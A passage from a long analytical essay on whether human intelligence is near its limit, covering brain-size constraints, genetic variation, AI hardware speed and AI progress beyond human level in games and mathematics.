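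Wiring is a subtler problem. In most mammals, neurons get larger as the cortex gains more of them, so a cortex with twice as many neurons weighs about three times as much. Primates mostly avoid this. Doubling a primate's cortical neurons makes its cortex only about 2.1 times as heavy, according to the scaling rules that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues use.

But primates still have to send signals across a larger brain. Suppose a brain doubles in volume without changing shape. Every long connection becomes 26% longer, so signals arrive later unless they travel 26% faster. The speed of an insulated nerve fibre rises roughly in line with its thickness, so each fibre must also be 26% thicker. A fibre that is 26% longer and 26% thicker takes up twice the space. If the same share of the larger brain is used for long fibres, it can fit only as many as before, though it has more neurons to connect.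 It must therefore have longer delays, leave more neurons without long connections, or use more of its volume for wiring.

This limit is real but gradual, and it fits the earlier estimate that a brain of our general design could have at most about 50% more processing power.

The birth canal is the most famous limit on brain size and the most disputed. In 1960 the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn called the conflict between upright walking and large-headed babies the "obstetrical dilemma", and proposed that humans resolved it by evolving to give birth at an earlier stage of the baby's development. *Take it to the limit* (Cordey, Webb and Haeusler, 2023) reports that a newborn human's brain is only 28% the size of its mother's, compared with an average of 43% in other primates.

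Holly Dunsworth and colleagues argued instead in 2012 that a pregnant woman can sustain energy use of no more than about 2.1 times her normal resting rate for months, and that labour begins when the growing fetus would push her past this limit. Their threshold came from a study of 12 British women. Cordey and colleagues gathered 12 studies covering 303 women. In four of the studies the average went above 2.1, and across all of them the mothers' energy use kept rising until birth instead of levelling off. They also calculated that a fetus would push its mother to the supposed limit at 40 weeks only if it weighed 4.9 kilograms. The mother's metabolism is therefore unlikely to be the main factor in when babies are born.

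That doesn't prove Washburn right. *There is an obstetrical dilemma* defends the idea of a conflict between pelvis and head, but accepts that human pregnancy is about as long as we would expect for a primate of our size. In *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique*, Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues (2026) measured pelvises in three dimensions. They found that humans have the tightest fit between head and pelvis of any ape, but that several smaller primates, such as squirrel monkeys and bushbabies, have a tighter one.

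Researchers also disagree about what keeps the human birth canal from widening. *Organ Size and Metabolic Rate Co‐Vary with Dimensions of the Obstetric Pelvis* describes a large British study in which women with wider canals walked more slowly and had more hip arthritis and pelvic floor disorders, but fewer emergency caesareans. The University of Vienna reported in 2026 that wider hips may tire the muscles used in walking, even if they hardly change the total energy walking takes. The IBS Center for Climate Physics' *Rethinking birth and bipedalism*, about a study of Neanderthal pelvises, denies that the trade-off is between birth and walking.

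This evidence doesn't show that the birth canal stopped human brains from evolving to be larger, because most brain growth happens after birth. If a newborn's brain stayed the same size but made up 25% of the adult's instead of 28%, the adult brain would be 12% larger. That would require the longer childhood that Bostrom and Sandberg considered so risky for our ancestors. The difficulty of birth is best seen as one of several disadvantages that increased together as brains got larger.

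Which biological constraint was strongest matters little to the argument about machines. Computers have limits too, such as heat and the cost of chips, but these differ from the ones that shaped our brains. The premise that biology limited brain size for reasons that do not apply to computers is therefore sound. It shows that machines can be bigger than brains, but not how much more intelligent the extra size would make them.

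### Unused genetic variation

Genetics provides a separate reason to think that human intelligence could be higher. Geneticists test whether variants at millions of places in the DNA of very large numbers of people go with higher or lower intelligence test scores. They have found a great many variants that do, nearly all with tiny effects.

This suggests that nobody comes close to having the best possible combination. Suppose that 10,000 variants affect intelligence, all by the same amount, and that the better and worse versions of each are equally common. Each person inherits two copies of each, so the number of better versions a person gets is like the number of heads in 20,000 coin tosses. The average is 10,000, and the standard deviation is about 71. About one person in a thousand gets 10,220 or more, and someone with 10,220 still lacks almost half of the better versions. Someone with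 all 20,000 would be about 140 standard deviations above average.

The physicist Stephen Hsu made this argument in 2014 and suggested that the best combination of genetic variants might correspond to an IQ of more than 1,000. That number has no clear meaning, because IQ scores are set by comparing people, with 15 points to a standard deviation, and nobody is 60 standard deviations above the average. The calculation also assumes that the variants' effects add up. They seem to do so roughly within the normal range, but thousands of changes that each make a brain slightly better might not work well together. Some of the variants may also harm other parts of the body, which could be one reason why evolution has not made them universal.

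Chicken breeding shows that selection can push a trait's average far beyond its original range, though it can also harm the animals. In a 2014 study, Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised chickens from lines kept unchanged since 1957 alongside a commercial breed from 2005, all on the same feed. At eight weeks the older birds weighed about 0.9 kilograms and the newer ones 4.2. Breeders had achieved this increase mostly by recombining variation that chickens already had, but fast-growing chickens are also prone to leg and heart problems. Weight is much simpler than intelligence, so the example shows only that a trait's present range need not be close to its biological limit.

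Shulman and Bostrom estimated that selecting the best of ten embryos would gain about 11.5 IQ points, which suggests how much of this variation people might be able to use. They also considered repeating the selection in the laboratory, by growing eggs and sperm from the chosen embryos' stem cells, and thought that ten rounds might add as many as 130 points.

In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues worked out what selection could achieve with the DNA predictions then available, instead of the far better ones that Shulman and Bostrom had assumed, and got about 2.5 points. A simple formula accounts for most of the difference:

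gain = *m* × 15 × √(*v*/2)

Here *m* is how many standard deviations the best embryo is expected to be above the average one, and *v* is the share of the variation in IQ that the DNA prediction explains. The 2 is there because embryos from the same parents have about half as much genetic variation as unrelated people. For ten embryos, *m* is 1.54. If the prediction explains half of the variation in IQ, the gain is the 11.5 points that Shulman and Bostrom calculated, and if it explains 5%, the gain is 3.7 points.

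Even that estimate is probably too high. Lee and Morris report that a DNA score's effect within families is only about 80% of its apparent effect in the population, because some of the apparent effect comes from differences between families. That reduces the gain to about 2.9 points. This is an average, and individual children can differ from it a great deal. Karavani and colleagues found that in most of the large families they studied, the child with the best DNA score for height was not the tallest.

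Predictions have improved since then. The Guardian reported in 2024 that staff at Heliospect Genomics, an American start-up, were telling customers to expect gains of more than six IQ points. By the formula, gaining six points from ten embryos requires a prediction that explains about 13% of the differences, or 21% after the reduction for families. Such a prediction is possible in principle, but the company's sales pitch is poor evidence that it has one.

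The gains are small because people can't yet predict intelligence well from DNA and have few embryos to choose from, so they are not evidence that higher intelligence is biologically impossible. A human brain could almost certainly be somewhat better than any that has existed, since nobody has had more than slightly over half of the genetic variants that favor intelligence. It is much less certain that a brain could be better by a margin that ordinary people would find astonishing, because the evidence for that depends on assuming that a linear trend continues far beyond any data.

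### What civilisation was waiting for

According to the first-to-civilisation argument, civilisation arises once brains become good enough. Experiments comparing children with apes suggest that the ability to learn from others was at least as important. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave many tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did no better than the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes, but about twice as well as either ape at learning from others and reading their intentions. Many of the apes were much older than the children, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but the contrast between the two kinds of test is striking.

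Lewis Dean and colleagues tested cumulative culture, in which each learner builds on what others have found out. They gave groups of animals and children a puzzle box with three stages, each dependent on the one before. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had solved the third stage. In five of eight groups of nursery-school children, at least two children solved it, in much less time. The children taught and copied one another and shared the rewards, and those who did these things most got furthest.

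Being born undeveloped may also have contributed to human intelligence. *The evolution of human altriciality and brain development in comparative context* describes a common view that it allows more of a baby's brain growth to happen where other people can influence it.

If civilisation depended on our ability to learn from others, our species may be near the minimum for that ability without being near the minimum for other abilities. We can't tell from this how far human ability in mathematics or engineering is from the maximum. The evidence also means that a lone machine should be compared with a person who has a library and colleagues, which is a much higher standard than one human brain.

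Another premise of the argument is that civilisation begins soon after a species becomes capable of it. Fossils from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco show that people had brains about as large as ours some 300,000 years ago. Simon Neubauer and colleagues found in 2018 that the brain gradually became rounder, reaching its modern shape between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Even taking the latest date, people had brains of modern size and shape for more than 20,000 years before anyone farmed.

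People in the Middle East, Mexico and New Guinea began farming independently within about 5,000 years of one another, although their ancestors had lived mostly apart for tens of thousands of years. It would be a remarkable coincidence if their brains had separately crossed a threshold at almost the same time. More likely, they had all inherited the ability to farm, and something else changed. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that the climate of the last ice age was too dry and changeable for farming, and that the air had too little carbon dioxide for crops to grow well.

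This counts against the claim that civilisation follows quickly. It counts less against the conclusion that we are close to the minimum, because at their earlier average rate, brains would have grown by only about 9% even in 300,000 years.

In 2021 Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues analysed almost a thousand skulls and concluded that human brains had shrunk in the past 3,000 years, perhaps because people could rely on knowledge stored by their societies. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski re-examined the data the next year and found no such decline. They pointed out that more than half of the skulls came from the past century, leaving few from the period of the supposed change. The case for a drop 3,000 years ago is therefore weak, though DeSilva and colleagues still maintain that people in the ice age had larger brains than we do.

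If they are right about that, people with slightly bigger brains than ours lived without cities for a very long time, which is more evidence that brain size was not what delayed civilisation. But given the correlations between brain size and IQ among living people, a 10% loss in brain size would correspond to only three or four IQ points, so it would hardly change our position relative to the minimum.

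Ancient DNA gives more direct evidence on whether evolution stopped when civilisation began. In 2024 Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues compared DNA from 8,433 people who had lived in Europe and western Asia over the past 14,000 years with DNA from 6,510 people living today. They found that variants now associated with higher intelligence test scores and more years of schooling had become more common, by more than chance would explain. They warned that it is unclear what selection was favouring, since nobody took such tests in the Bronze Age. The variants might have spread because they affected health or patience, for example. The trend has also not been constant. In 2017 Augustine Kong and colleagues found that variants linked to more schooling had become slightly rarer among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990.

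If Akbari and colleagues are right, the argument's assumption that our brains have hardly changed since farming began is less secure, and we may be further above the minimum than the first farmers were. Their result also makes it less plausible that we are at the maximum, because selection could not have kept raising an ability that had already reached its limit.

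## Neuron speed checked against real hardware and real AI systems

Good, Drexler and Bostrom found that electronic parts work at least a million times faster than neurons. They had no machine that could hold a conversation, so they couldn't check how this ratio would affect the speed of thinking. Anyone can now time such a machine. The fastest large language models of 2026 write a few hundred times faster than a person types, although their chips' clocks tick roughly ten million times as often as a neuron fires.

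### From a clock tick to a word

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. When writing, it must finish each token before starting the next, because each depends on all the earlier ones. For every token, the computer passes numbers through a stack of layers, often about a hundred, and in each layer it multiplies large tables of numbers called matrices. Each addition or multiplication of two numbers is called a floating-point operation. AI companies mostly use GPUs, chips that perform many of these operations at once. A good GPU performs about 10^15 per second.

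Ege Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, calculated how long a large model needs for one token on a GPU whose clock ticks about a billion times a second:

- One tick takes about a nanosecond.
- Fetching a number from the chip's nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and from the next nearest 200 to 350.
- These delays and others add up, so even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks.
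- A multiplication large enough to keep most of the chip busy takes about 100 microseconds.
- A model with 100 layers needs at least 200 such multiplications in a row, which take 20 milliseconds.

That allows 50 tokens a second. During each token the clock ticks about 28 million times, while a fast neuron fires two to four times.

The GPU can work on many customers' requests during the same 20 milliseconds, but this doesn't make any one answer arrive sooner. Erdil concluded that the AI systems of the time didn't think faster than people in any meaningful sense. He preferred to compare total computing power. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, eight billion people perform 8 × 10^24, and AI would overtake humanity when all its chips together performed more. That is a sensible measure of how much thinking gets done, but not of how soon a long chain of reasoning will finish, which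 was the point of Drexler's and Vinge's examples.

The limit of 50 tokens a second was partly due to cost. If each of the 200 multiplications took only the minimum 4.5 microseconds, a token would take 0.9 milliseconds, and the model could write about 1,100 tokens a second. But a large model needs bigger multiplications than that, so to reach this speed its owner would have to spread the model over many chips and leave most of their capacity idle.

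### The fastest systems of 2026

Two years later, some customers could pay for that kind of speed. According to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), its GPT-5.6 Sol model could write up to 750 tokens a second from August, up to 14 times its standard speed. Dividing 750 by 14 gives a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second, almost exactly what Erdil had calculated.

The fast version ran on Cerebras chips. On a GPU, most of the delay comes from moving the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from separate memory chips to the processor for each new token. Joyce Er (2026) explains in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* that Cerebras makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, each with 44 gigabytes of memory, so the weights can stay on the chip that uses them. GPUs have become faster too. Harris (2026) reported in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s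 GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* that by October, OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra could run on GPUs at up to eight times its standard speed.

The company Taalas went further and built a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, into the circuits of a chip. Ljubisa Bajic's *The path to ubiquitous AI* gives its speed as 17,000 tokens a second for a single user. The model is small and far from the best, and the chip stores its weights at such low precision that its answers get somewhat worse. But each token takes only 59 microseconds, and the model has 32 layers, so each layer takes less than two microseconds on average. The GPU in Erdil's calculation needed more than twice that for its smallest multiplication.

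People usually speak at about 150 words a minute. In 2019, Marc Brysbaert combined 190 studies of reading and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute. Erdil put fast typing at about one word a second, or 60 a minute. The table shows how much faster the models are than people at each of these.

| | Tokens a second | Compared with fast typing | Compared with speech | Compared with silent reading |
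|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model on GPUs, 2024 | 50 | 38 times | 15 times | 9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | 750 | 560 times | 225 times | 140 times |
| Hard-wired Llama 3.1 8B | 17,000 | 13,000 times | 5,100 times | 3,200 times |

Erdil assumed fewer words per token, which would roughly halve these figures. But the last column understates the models' relative speed, because it compares their writing with human reading. A model can read much faster than it writes, since it can process all the words of a finished text in parallel.

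The order of the rows also shows a tradeoff between speed and capability. Models with fewer layers finish each token sooner but usually think less well, and the fastest system in the table is by far the least capable.

### Ten bits a second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (December 2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister tried to find a more precise measure of thinking than words. They measured human behaviour in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. A very fast typist hits about ten keys a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about ten bits a second. Zheng and Meister got similar figures for speech, video games and solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded. They estimate that our senses take in about a billion bits a second.

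GPT-5.6 Sol's fast version produces about 3,000 bits a second, or 300 times the human figure, assuming four letters per token and one bit per letter.

Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected in 2025 that the estimate of ten bits a second leaves out most of what the brain does, such as constantly adjusting dozens of muscles to keep us upright. Their objection is fair if the estimate is meant to cover the whole brain, but less so if it is meant to cover only deliberate choices.

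The more serious problem for a comparison with machines is that the estimate measures what people do, not how much they think. A chess player who spends twenty minutes choosing one of thirty legal moves produces about five bits, or one bit every four minutes, but that low rate doesn't mean the player was barely thinking. Counting a language model's output could instead overstate its thinking, because models often write thousands of tokens of working before a short answer, and some of that working may contribute little to the answer.

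Timing whole tasks is a better way to compare speed. Er reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's fast version answered all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test that usually requires a doctorate in the relevant subject, in 11 hours and 11 minutes, an average of 16 seconds a question. If a specialist needed half an hour for each, the model would be about 110 times faster. The half hour is a guess, but no reasonable guess would make the model a million times faster.

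### What the transistors would allow

Yudkowsky and Soares's figure of 10,000 is for how fast a mind could run if somebody built it for speed out of the transistors available in 2025. Erdil looked at how fast existing models run on the chips that companies use, so they could both be right.

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* begins with a very simple machine in which groups of transistors record which neurons are firing and fixed circuits work out which will fire next. It would run at the full speed of its transistors, but the supplement says it probably could not do a brain's work, because spikes rise and fall at different rates and fixed circuits could not learn. The supplement therefore allows a thousand sequential steps for each spike, as if the spike's strength changed 999 times on its way and the machine had to calculate each change in turn.

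The allowance is for a thousand steps in series, not a thousand transistors. A circuit that multiplies two numbers contains thousands of transistors but can finish in a few ticks, because most of them work at the same time. The objection that a neuron does far more than a thousand transistors could do therefore doesn't count against the allowance. However, the allowance covers only sending a spike, not the computation that determines whether the neuron sends one. Yudkowsky and Soares say there is no consensus on how many transistors that computation needs, but they would be surprised if it took many more than a thousand steps in series.

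The hard-wired Llama allows a rough check of the disputed figure of 10,000. If we treat one layer of the model as the counterpart of one round of firing in the brain, the chip completes about 540,000 rounds a second (17,000 tokens a second × 32 layers). A fast neuron fires about a hundred times a second, so by this measure the chip is about 5,400 times faster, within a factor of two of the disputed figure. That figure no longer looks far-fetched, though the chip runs a small model and nobody knows whether a layer does as much as a round of firing.

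It is less certain that the same could be done for a large model. In the comments on Erdil's post, an engineer who works on AI chips proposed giving each of the 175 billion connections in GPT-3, a large model from 2020, its own multiplier. This would take about 310,000 times as many multipliers as a leading GPU of the time had, but the engineer thought the model could then run up to a million times faster than a brain.

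Erdil replied that size limits speed. A single chip with 10^15 multipliers would cover about two square kilometres, and light takes so long to cross it that its parts could run in sync at only about 300,000 cycles a second. The engineer answered that nobody would build it as one chip. Thousands of chips connected by optical fibre could each handle part of the model at full speed. Er describes a modest version of this, in which Cerebras spreads a model's layers over several wafers. The engineer also thought customers would get more value from slower machines that shared their hardware, and most customers have so far chosen those.

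### How much work is one neuron?

The price of such a machine depends on how much computing a brain does. Moravec's and Bostrom's estimates in 1998 ran from 10^14 to 10^17 operations a second. In 2020 Joe Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, compared four methods of estimating it in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* One of them counts signals, as Bostrom had:

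10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals a second × 1 to 100 operations a signal = 10^13 to 10^17

Bostrom had assumed a hundred signals a second at each synapse, which is near the maximum for a typical neuron and far above the average. Carlsmith's range still reaches almost as high as Bostrom's figure because he allowed for more computation per signal. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second would be enough to do everything a brain does, given the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10^21.

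A study published the next year gives a reason to consider a number as high as 10^21. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial neural networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when a detailed computer simulation of one neuron from a rat's cortex would fire. They needed a network five to eight layers deep. When they removed one kind of receptor from the simulated neuron, a single hidden layer was enough, so most of the difficulty came from processing in the neuron's branches before it fires.

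A network like theirs performs very roughly ten million operations for each millisecond of the neuron's activity, or 10^10 per second. For 86 billion neurons, the total is close to 10^21 operations per second.

This is probably much too high as an estimate of what thinking requires. Most of the brain's neurons are tiny cells in the cerebellum with only a few inputs each, and a program might do the same job as a group of neurons without copying any of them, as Moravec had proposed. Existing AI also suggests that the estimate is too high. Erdil estimated that one token takes 10^11 to 10^12 operations. Even if the best models of 2026 need ten times the upper figure, at 50 tokens a second they use 5 × 10^14 operations a second. That is less than Carlsmith's central estimate, and these models do some kinds of work as well as experts.

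If a neuron is equivalent to five to eight layers, the hard-wired chip's speed advantage over the brain falls from a factor of 5,400 to between 700 and 1,100. That reduction is small compared with the millionfold rise in the number of operations, because nearly all the extra operations can happen at the same time.

The cost of running a brain's worth of computing 10,000 times faster depends on how much computing a brain does. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, the speedup takes the arithmetic of about 10,000 leading GPUs from 2024, which many companies have. If it performs 10^21, the speedup takes ten billion of those GPUs, which would draw about twice as much electricity as the world generates.

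### The energy bill

Landauer's limit is the minimum energy physically needed to erase one bit of information, about 0.018 electronvolts at body temperature. Moravec had calculated that the brain used about a hundred million times this minimum, which seemed to leave much room for better machines. Some people doubt, however, that computers can ever become much more efficient than brains.

Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Brain Efficiency*, argues that the realistic minimum energy is much higher. A bit stored with the bare minimum of energy is as likely to be wrong as right, and a reliable one needs up to one electronvolt. Cannell estimates that sending a signal takes about as much energy again for each nanometre of wire. A synapse also has to multiply the incoming signal by a stored strength, which he estimates takes about 100,000 charged particles at eight-bit precision. He concludes that the brain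 is within about a factor of ten of the best possible efficiency for its size, and that the GPUs of 2021 were within a factor of ten to a hundred of theirs.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that a signal at a synapse gives off more than a million times the minimum heat. Cannell's figures imply something similar, since 100,000 particles at a tenth of an electronvolt each use about half a million times Landauer's limit for one bit. The dispute is about whether a better design could do a synapse's job with far fewer particles. In 2023, critics also attacked Cannell's figure for wires, arguing that Landauer's limit applies to erasing information and that moving a bit along a wire doesn't require erasing it at every nanometre. That seems right, and Cannell exempts light signals and superconducting wires, though he thinks both are impractical inside a chip.

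Cannell expects a slower takeoff because he thinks hardware will have little room to improve after AI matches the brain. But even if a machine were only as efficient as the brain, it could run 10,000 times faster by using 10,000 times the power, which is 200 kilowatts, or about as much as 300 GPUs use. Cannell calculates that a brain-like computer running at a billion ticks a second would need about ten megawatts and would be hotter than the surface of the sun without powerful cooling. Drexler had described much the same machine in 1986, including its water cooling. A modern data centre can use many times ten megawatts.

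Cannell also has a good explanation of why neurons are so slow. A fixed amount of energy can run either a small, very fast memory or an enormous, slow one, and he argues that the slow one is more useful for learning. So the slowness of neurons comes from the brain's 20-watt energy limit, not from careless design as some of the early writers implied. The argument for faster machines still holds, because a faster machine would only require a larger electricity supply.

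Limited memory also makes it easier to run more minds than faster ones on hardware like the GPUs of 2021. Cannell estimated that one such GPU could do enough arithmetic to run a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed. Holding the network would take about a thousand GPUs, which could then run a thousand copies of it at once.

### Eleven days for Fermat

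A large project in 2026 shows how much copies can do. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. Before a computer can check the proof, someone must rewrite it in a formal language such as Lean, including every step that human readers would find obvious. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project to do this in 2024 and expected it to take years.

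In August 2026, a team of dozens of copies of Anthropic's model Claude, working largely on their own, finished the proof in 11 days. Anthropic reports that the proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems and fills 13 million lines, more than five times the length of Lean's main mathematics library. People occasionally suggested what to do next but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

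Buzzard's project had five years of funding, and its first aim was only to reduce the theorem to results known by the 1980s. Five years is about 170 times as long as 11 days. If people had needed ten years for the whole proof, the agents would have been about 330 times faster.

Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of this came from parallel work. The agents wrote about six billion tokens, or 6,300 a second. A single agent writing 50 tokens a second would have needed 3.8 years to write that many, not much less than Buzzard's team had planned for the first part. At 750 tokens a second, it would have needed three months. These figures are only a guide, because a lone agent might have wasted fewer tokens on coordination or more on losing track of the work. But they suggest that most of the gain over the human team came from many agents working nonstop, and much less from the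 speed of each one.

In the first attempts, the copies soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after the team moved them to Prove2Me, a platform built by DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, and its collaborators. Prove2Me maps how all the statements in the proof depend on each other. Once an agent has stated a theorem precisely, others can use it in their own proofs while its proof is still in progress, so work that would otherwise have to happen in sequence can happen in parallel.

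This works only if the statements are true, so other agents usually checked each one before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones early. The agents were worse at predicting their own pace. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, on the morning of the fifth day their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major step, but they finished it at about 9:40 that evening.

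People had already proved Fermat's Last Theorem, so the statements the agents needed were roughly known, and they could divide up the work from the start. Someone looking for a new proof doesn't know those statements in advance. Copies can still help by trying different approaches at the same time, and OpenAI used 10,000 agents to settle a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as Quanta Magazine reported. But extra copies help little when each idea depends on the one before.

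### Waiting for results

Mathematics depends less on the outside world than almost any other subject, but the Fermat agents still had to wait for Lean to check their work. Prove2Me shortened the wait by keeping statements and proofs in separate files.

Other work involves more waiting. Er reports that the fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol finished the office and professional tasks in the GDPval test 5.6 times faster than the standard version. If the model itself was writing 14 times faster, about 12% of the original time must have been spent on other steps, such as running programs or opening files. Unless those steps also sped up, even a model that wrote infinitely fast would finish less than nine times faster than the standard version.

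OpenAI describes the same thing in its own research. Its staff used to start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning. With the faster model, they can run several rounds in a working day. This is a large improvement but less than 14-fold, even though these experiments run on computers.

Making faster chips also involves waiting. Bajic says that Taalas needs "only two months" to turn a new model into hardware, which is quick for a chip. In that time, the company's existing chip could generate as much text as a typist would in about 2,000 years of nonstop work.

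## AI performance above the human range, 1997 to 2026

To find out whether human intelligence is near the maximum, we can look at tasks on which machines have beaten the best humans and see how much further the machines improved. Speed alone isn't enough evidence, because a machine that writes quickly doesn't necessarily write well. Games are the easiest place to start, since they have clear winners and decades of records.

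### Crossing the human range in games

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates computers overtaking humans at chess to 2006. It rejects the more common date of 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, because winning one match doesn't make a machine the stronger player overall. Human chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2882, Magnus Carlsen's record. The first complete chess program, in 1957, played at roughly 800. In 2006 the program Rybka was rated 2902, above the highest human rating up to then, Kasparov's 2851. Computers therefore took about 49 years to cross the human range.

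The starting figure is unreliable because it comes from a graph by Moravec that gives no source. But better records also show that chess programs moved slowly through the human range. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the top program on the Swedish computer rating list in 1984 had 1631 points, a little above an average player's 1500. Programs took another 21 years to pass the best humans.

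AI also took decades to cross the human range in other games. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) puts the time at over 30 years for Go, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) puts it at 33 to 38 years for draughts.

| Game | Beginner level | Above the best humans | Years to cross | Progress afterwards, as of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
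| Draughts | 1956 to 1961 | 1994 | 33 to 38 | 13 years, ending in perfect play |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 | at least 14 years |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 | at least 3 years |

Programs took about 21 years to get from beginner to high professional level in the video game StarCraft, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020).

These times don't fit Yudkowsky's line, which places the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side and has AI passing both at nearly the same moment. The first chess program was already about as good as a beginner, and computers then stayed within the human range for half a century. A defender of the line could reply that it measures general intelligence, and that a mouse can't play chess at all, so game records leave out the long stretch of the line below humans. That reply is fair, but a defender who makes it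 concedes that people differ widely in ability on particular tasks.

AI has crossed the human range much faster in some tasks. AI Impacts (2020) reports that on ImageNet, a test of naming the objects in photographs, computers went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in three years. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best AI models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs in six months, though only at its basic difficulty. Years are a poor measure of the distance between levels of ability, because companies now spend vastly more on AI in a year than anyone ever spent on draughts.

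What happened above the human range is more useful for judging headroom. In July 2020 the best chess program had 3558 points, 676 more than Carlsen's record. By the rating formula, a player with that lead should score

1 / (1 + 10^(−676/400)) ≈ 98%

of the available points, counting a draw as half. The Swedish list rates computers separately from people, so the comparison is only approximate, but the gap is far too large for this to change the result.

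Chess programs gained about 43 rating points a year as they rose from 800 to 2902, and about 47 a year from there to 3558. Their progress didn't slow when they passed the best human. If Kasparov and Carlsen had been close to a natural limit, progress should have become harder around their level.

In Go the next step was even quicker. In May 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. Five months later, DeepMind announced a new version that beat the May version in 89 games out of 100, which corresponds to a lead of about 360 rating points.

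In draughts, by contrast, the best human was already very close to perfect play. Marion Tinsley, who lost fewer than ten games in 45 years, met the program Chinook in 1994, and they drew all six games before Tinsley withdrew because of illness. In 2007 Chinook's developers proved that perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw. Nobody could have inferred how close Tinsley was to perfect play from his lead over other people, because a champion can be far ahead of everyone else and still be far from perfect.

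### Can a machine outplay its teachers?

Language models learn mostly by imitating text that people wrote, which suggests an obvious limit. A perfect imitator of people would perform like people.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained three models of the kind behind chatbots on records of games between weak players on the website Lichess. The first model's training games included only players rated up to 1000, the second's up to 1300 and the third's up to 1500. The records did not mark which moves were good. The first two models played at about 1500, which put the first about 500 points above the strongest player it had learned from.

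This depended on how the models chose their moves. Such a model gives each possible move a probability and normally picks a move at random in proportion to these probabilities. A setting called the temperature, *T*, changes the proportions by raising each probability to the power 1/*T*. Suppose that 40% of weak players would find the best move in some position, and the rest would split equally among four mistakes. At a temperature of 1, a model trained on their games finds the best move 40% of the time, as they do. At 0.5 it finds it 64% of the time, and at 0.1 more than 99.9%. In effect, a low temperature lets the players vote on each move, and the model plays the most popular one.

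Zhang and colleagues proved that a low temperature can let a model surpass its teachers, but only if the teachers make different mistakes. If most weak players would fall into the same trap, the model will fall into it every time. The third model played no better than the 1500-rated players it had learned from, apparently because their games were less varied. Imitation can therefore produce a system better than its teachers, but it offers no way to find a move that hardly anyone would play, and even the successful models were only average players.

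Reinforcement learning systems can learn without teachers by trying things and becoming more likely to repeat whatever leads to success. The AlphaGo version that won 89 games out of 100 learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games.

A language model can learn from problems whose answers a computer can check, much as a game-playing program learns from winning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that had practised on such problems without any examples of human reasoning. Its score on a hard American mathematics competition for schools rose from 15.6% to 71%.

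Some researchers doubted that this kind of reinforcement learning taught models anything new. Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that the original models, given a few hundred attempts at each problem, solved at least as many problems as the trained ones. The training seemed mainly to make rare successes common, much as lowering the sampling temperature does. That was a reasonable conclusion about the models they tested, but it is less of a restriction than it sounds, because a correct proof that appears once in ten thousand attempts is still useful if someone can identify it.

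### Problems that nobody had solved

Open problems are a better test than exams, because no person has written down the answer for a model to imitate.

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how mathematicians tried Google DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in the spring of 2025. The results were modest. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solutions to 23 problems, matched them on 36 and fell short on eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, said an expert might have got any one of these results in a few months.

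Eighteen months later, AI had helped to settle the most famous open problem in mathematics, the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it concerns prime numbers. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, and a formula estimates how many there are below any given number. The hypothesis limits the estimate's error. Mathematicians usually state it as a claim about the Riemann zeta function, that its infinitely many zeros all lie on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

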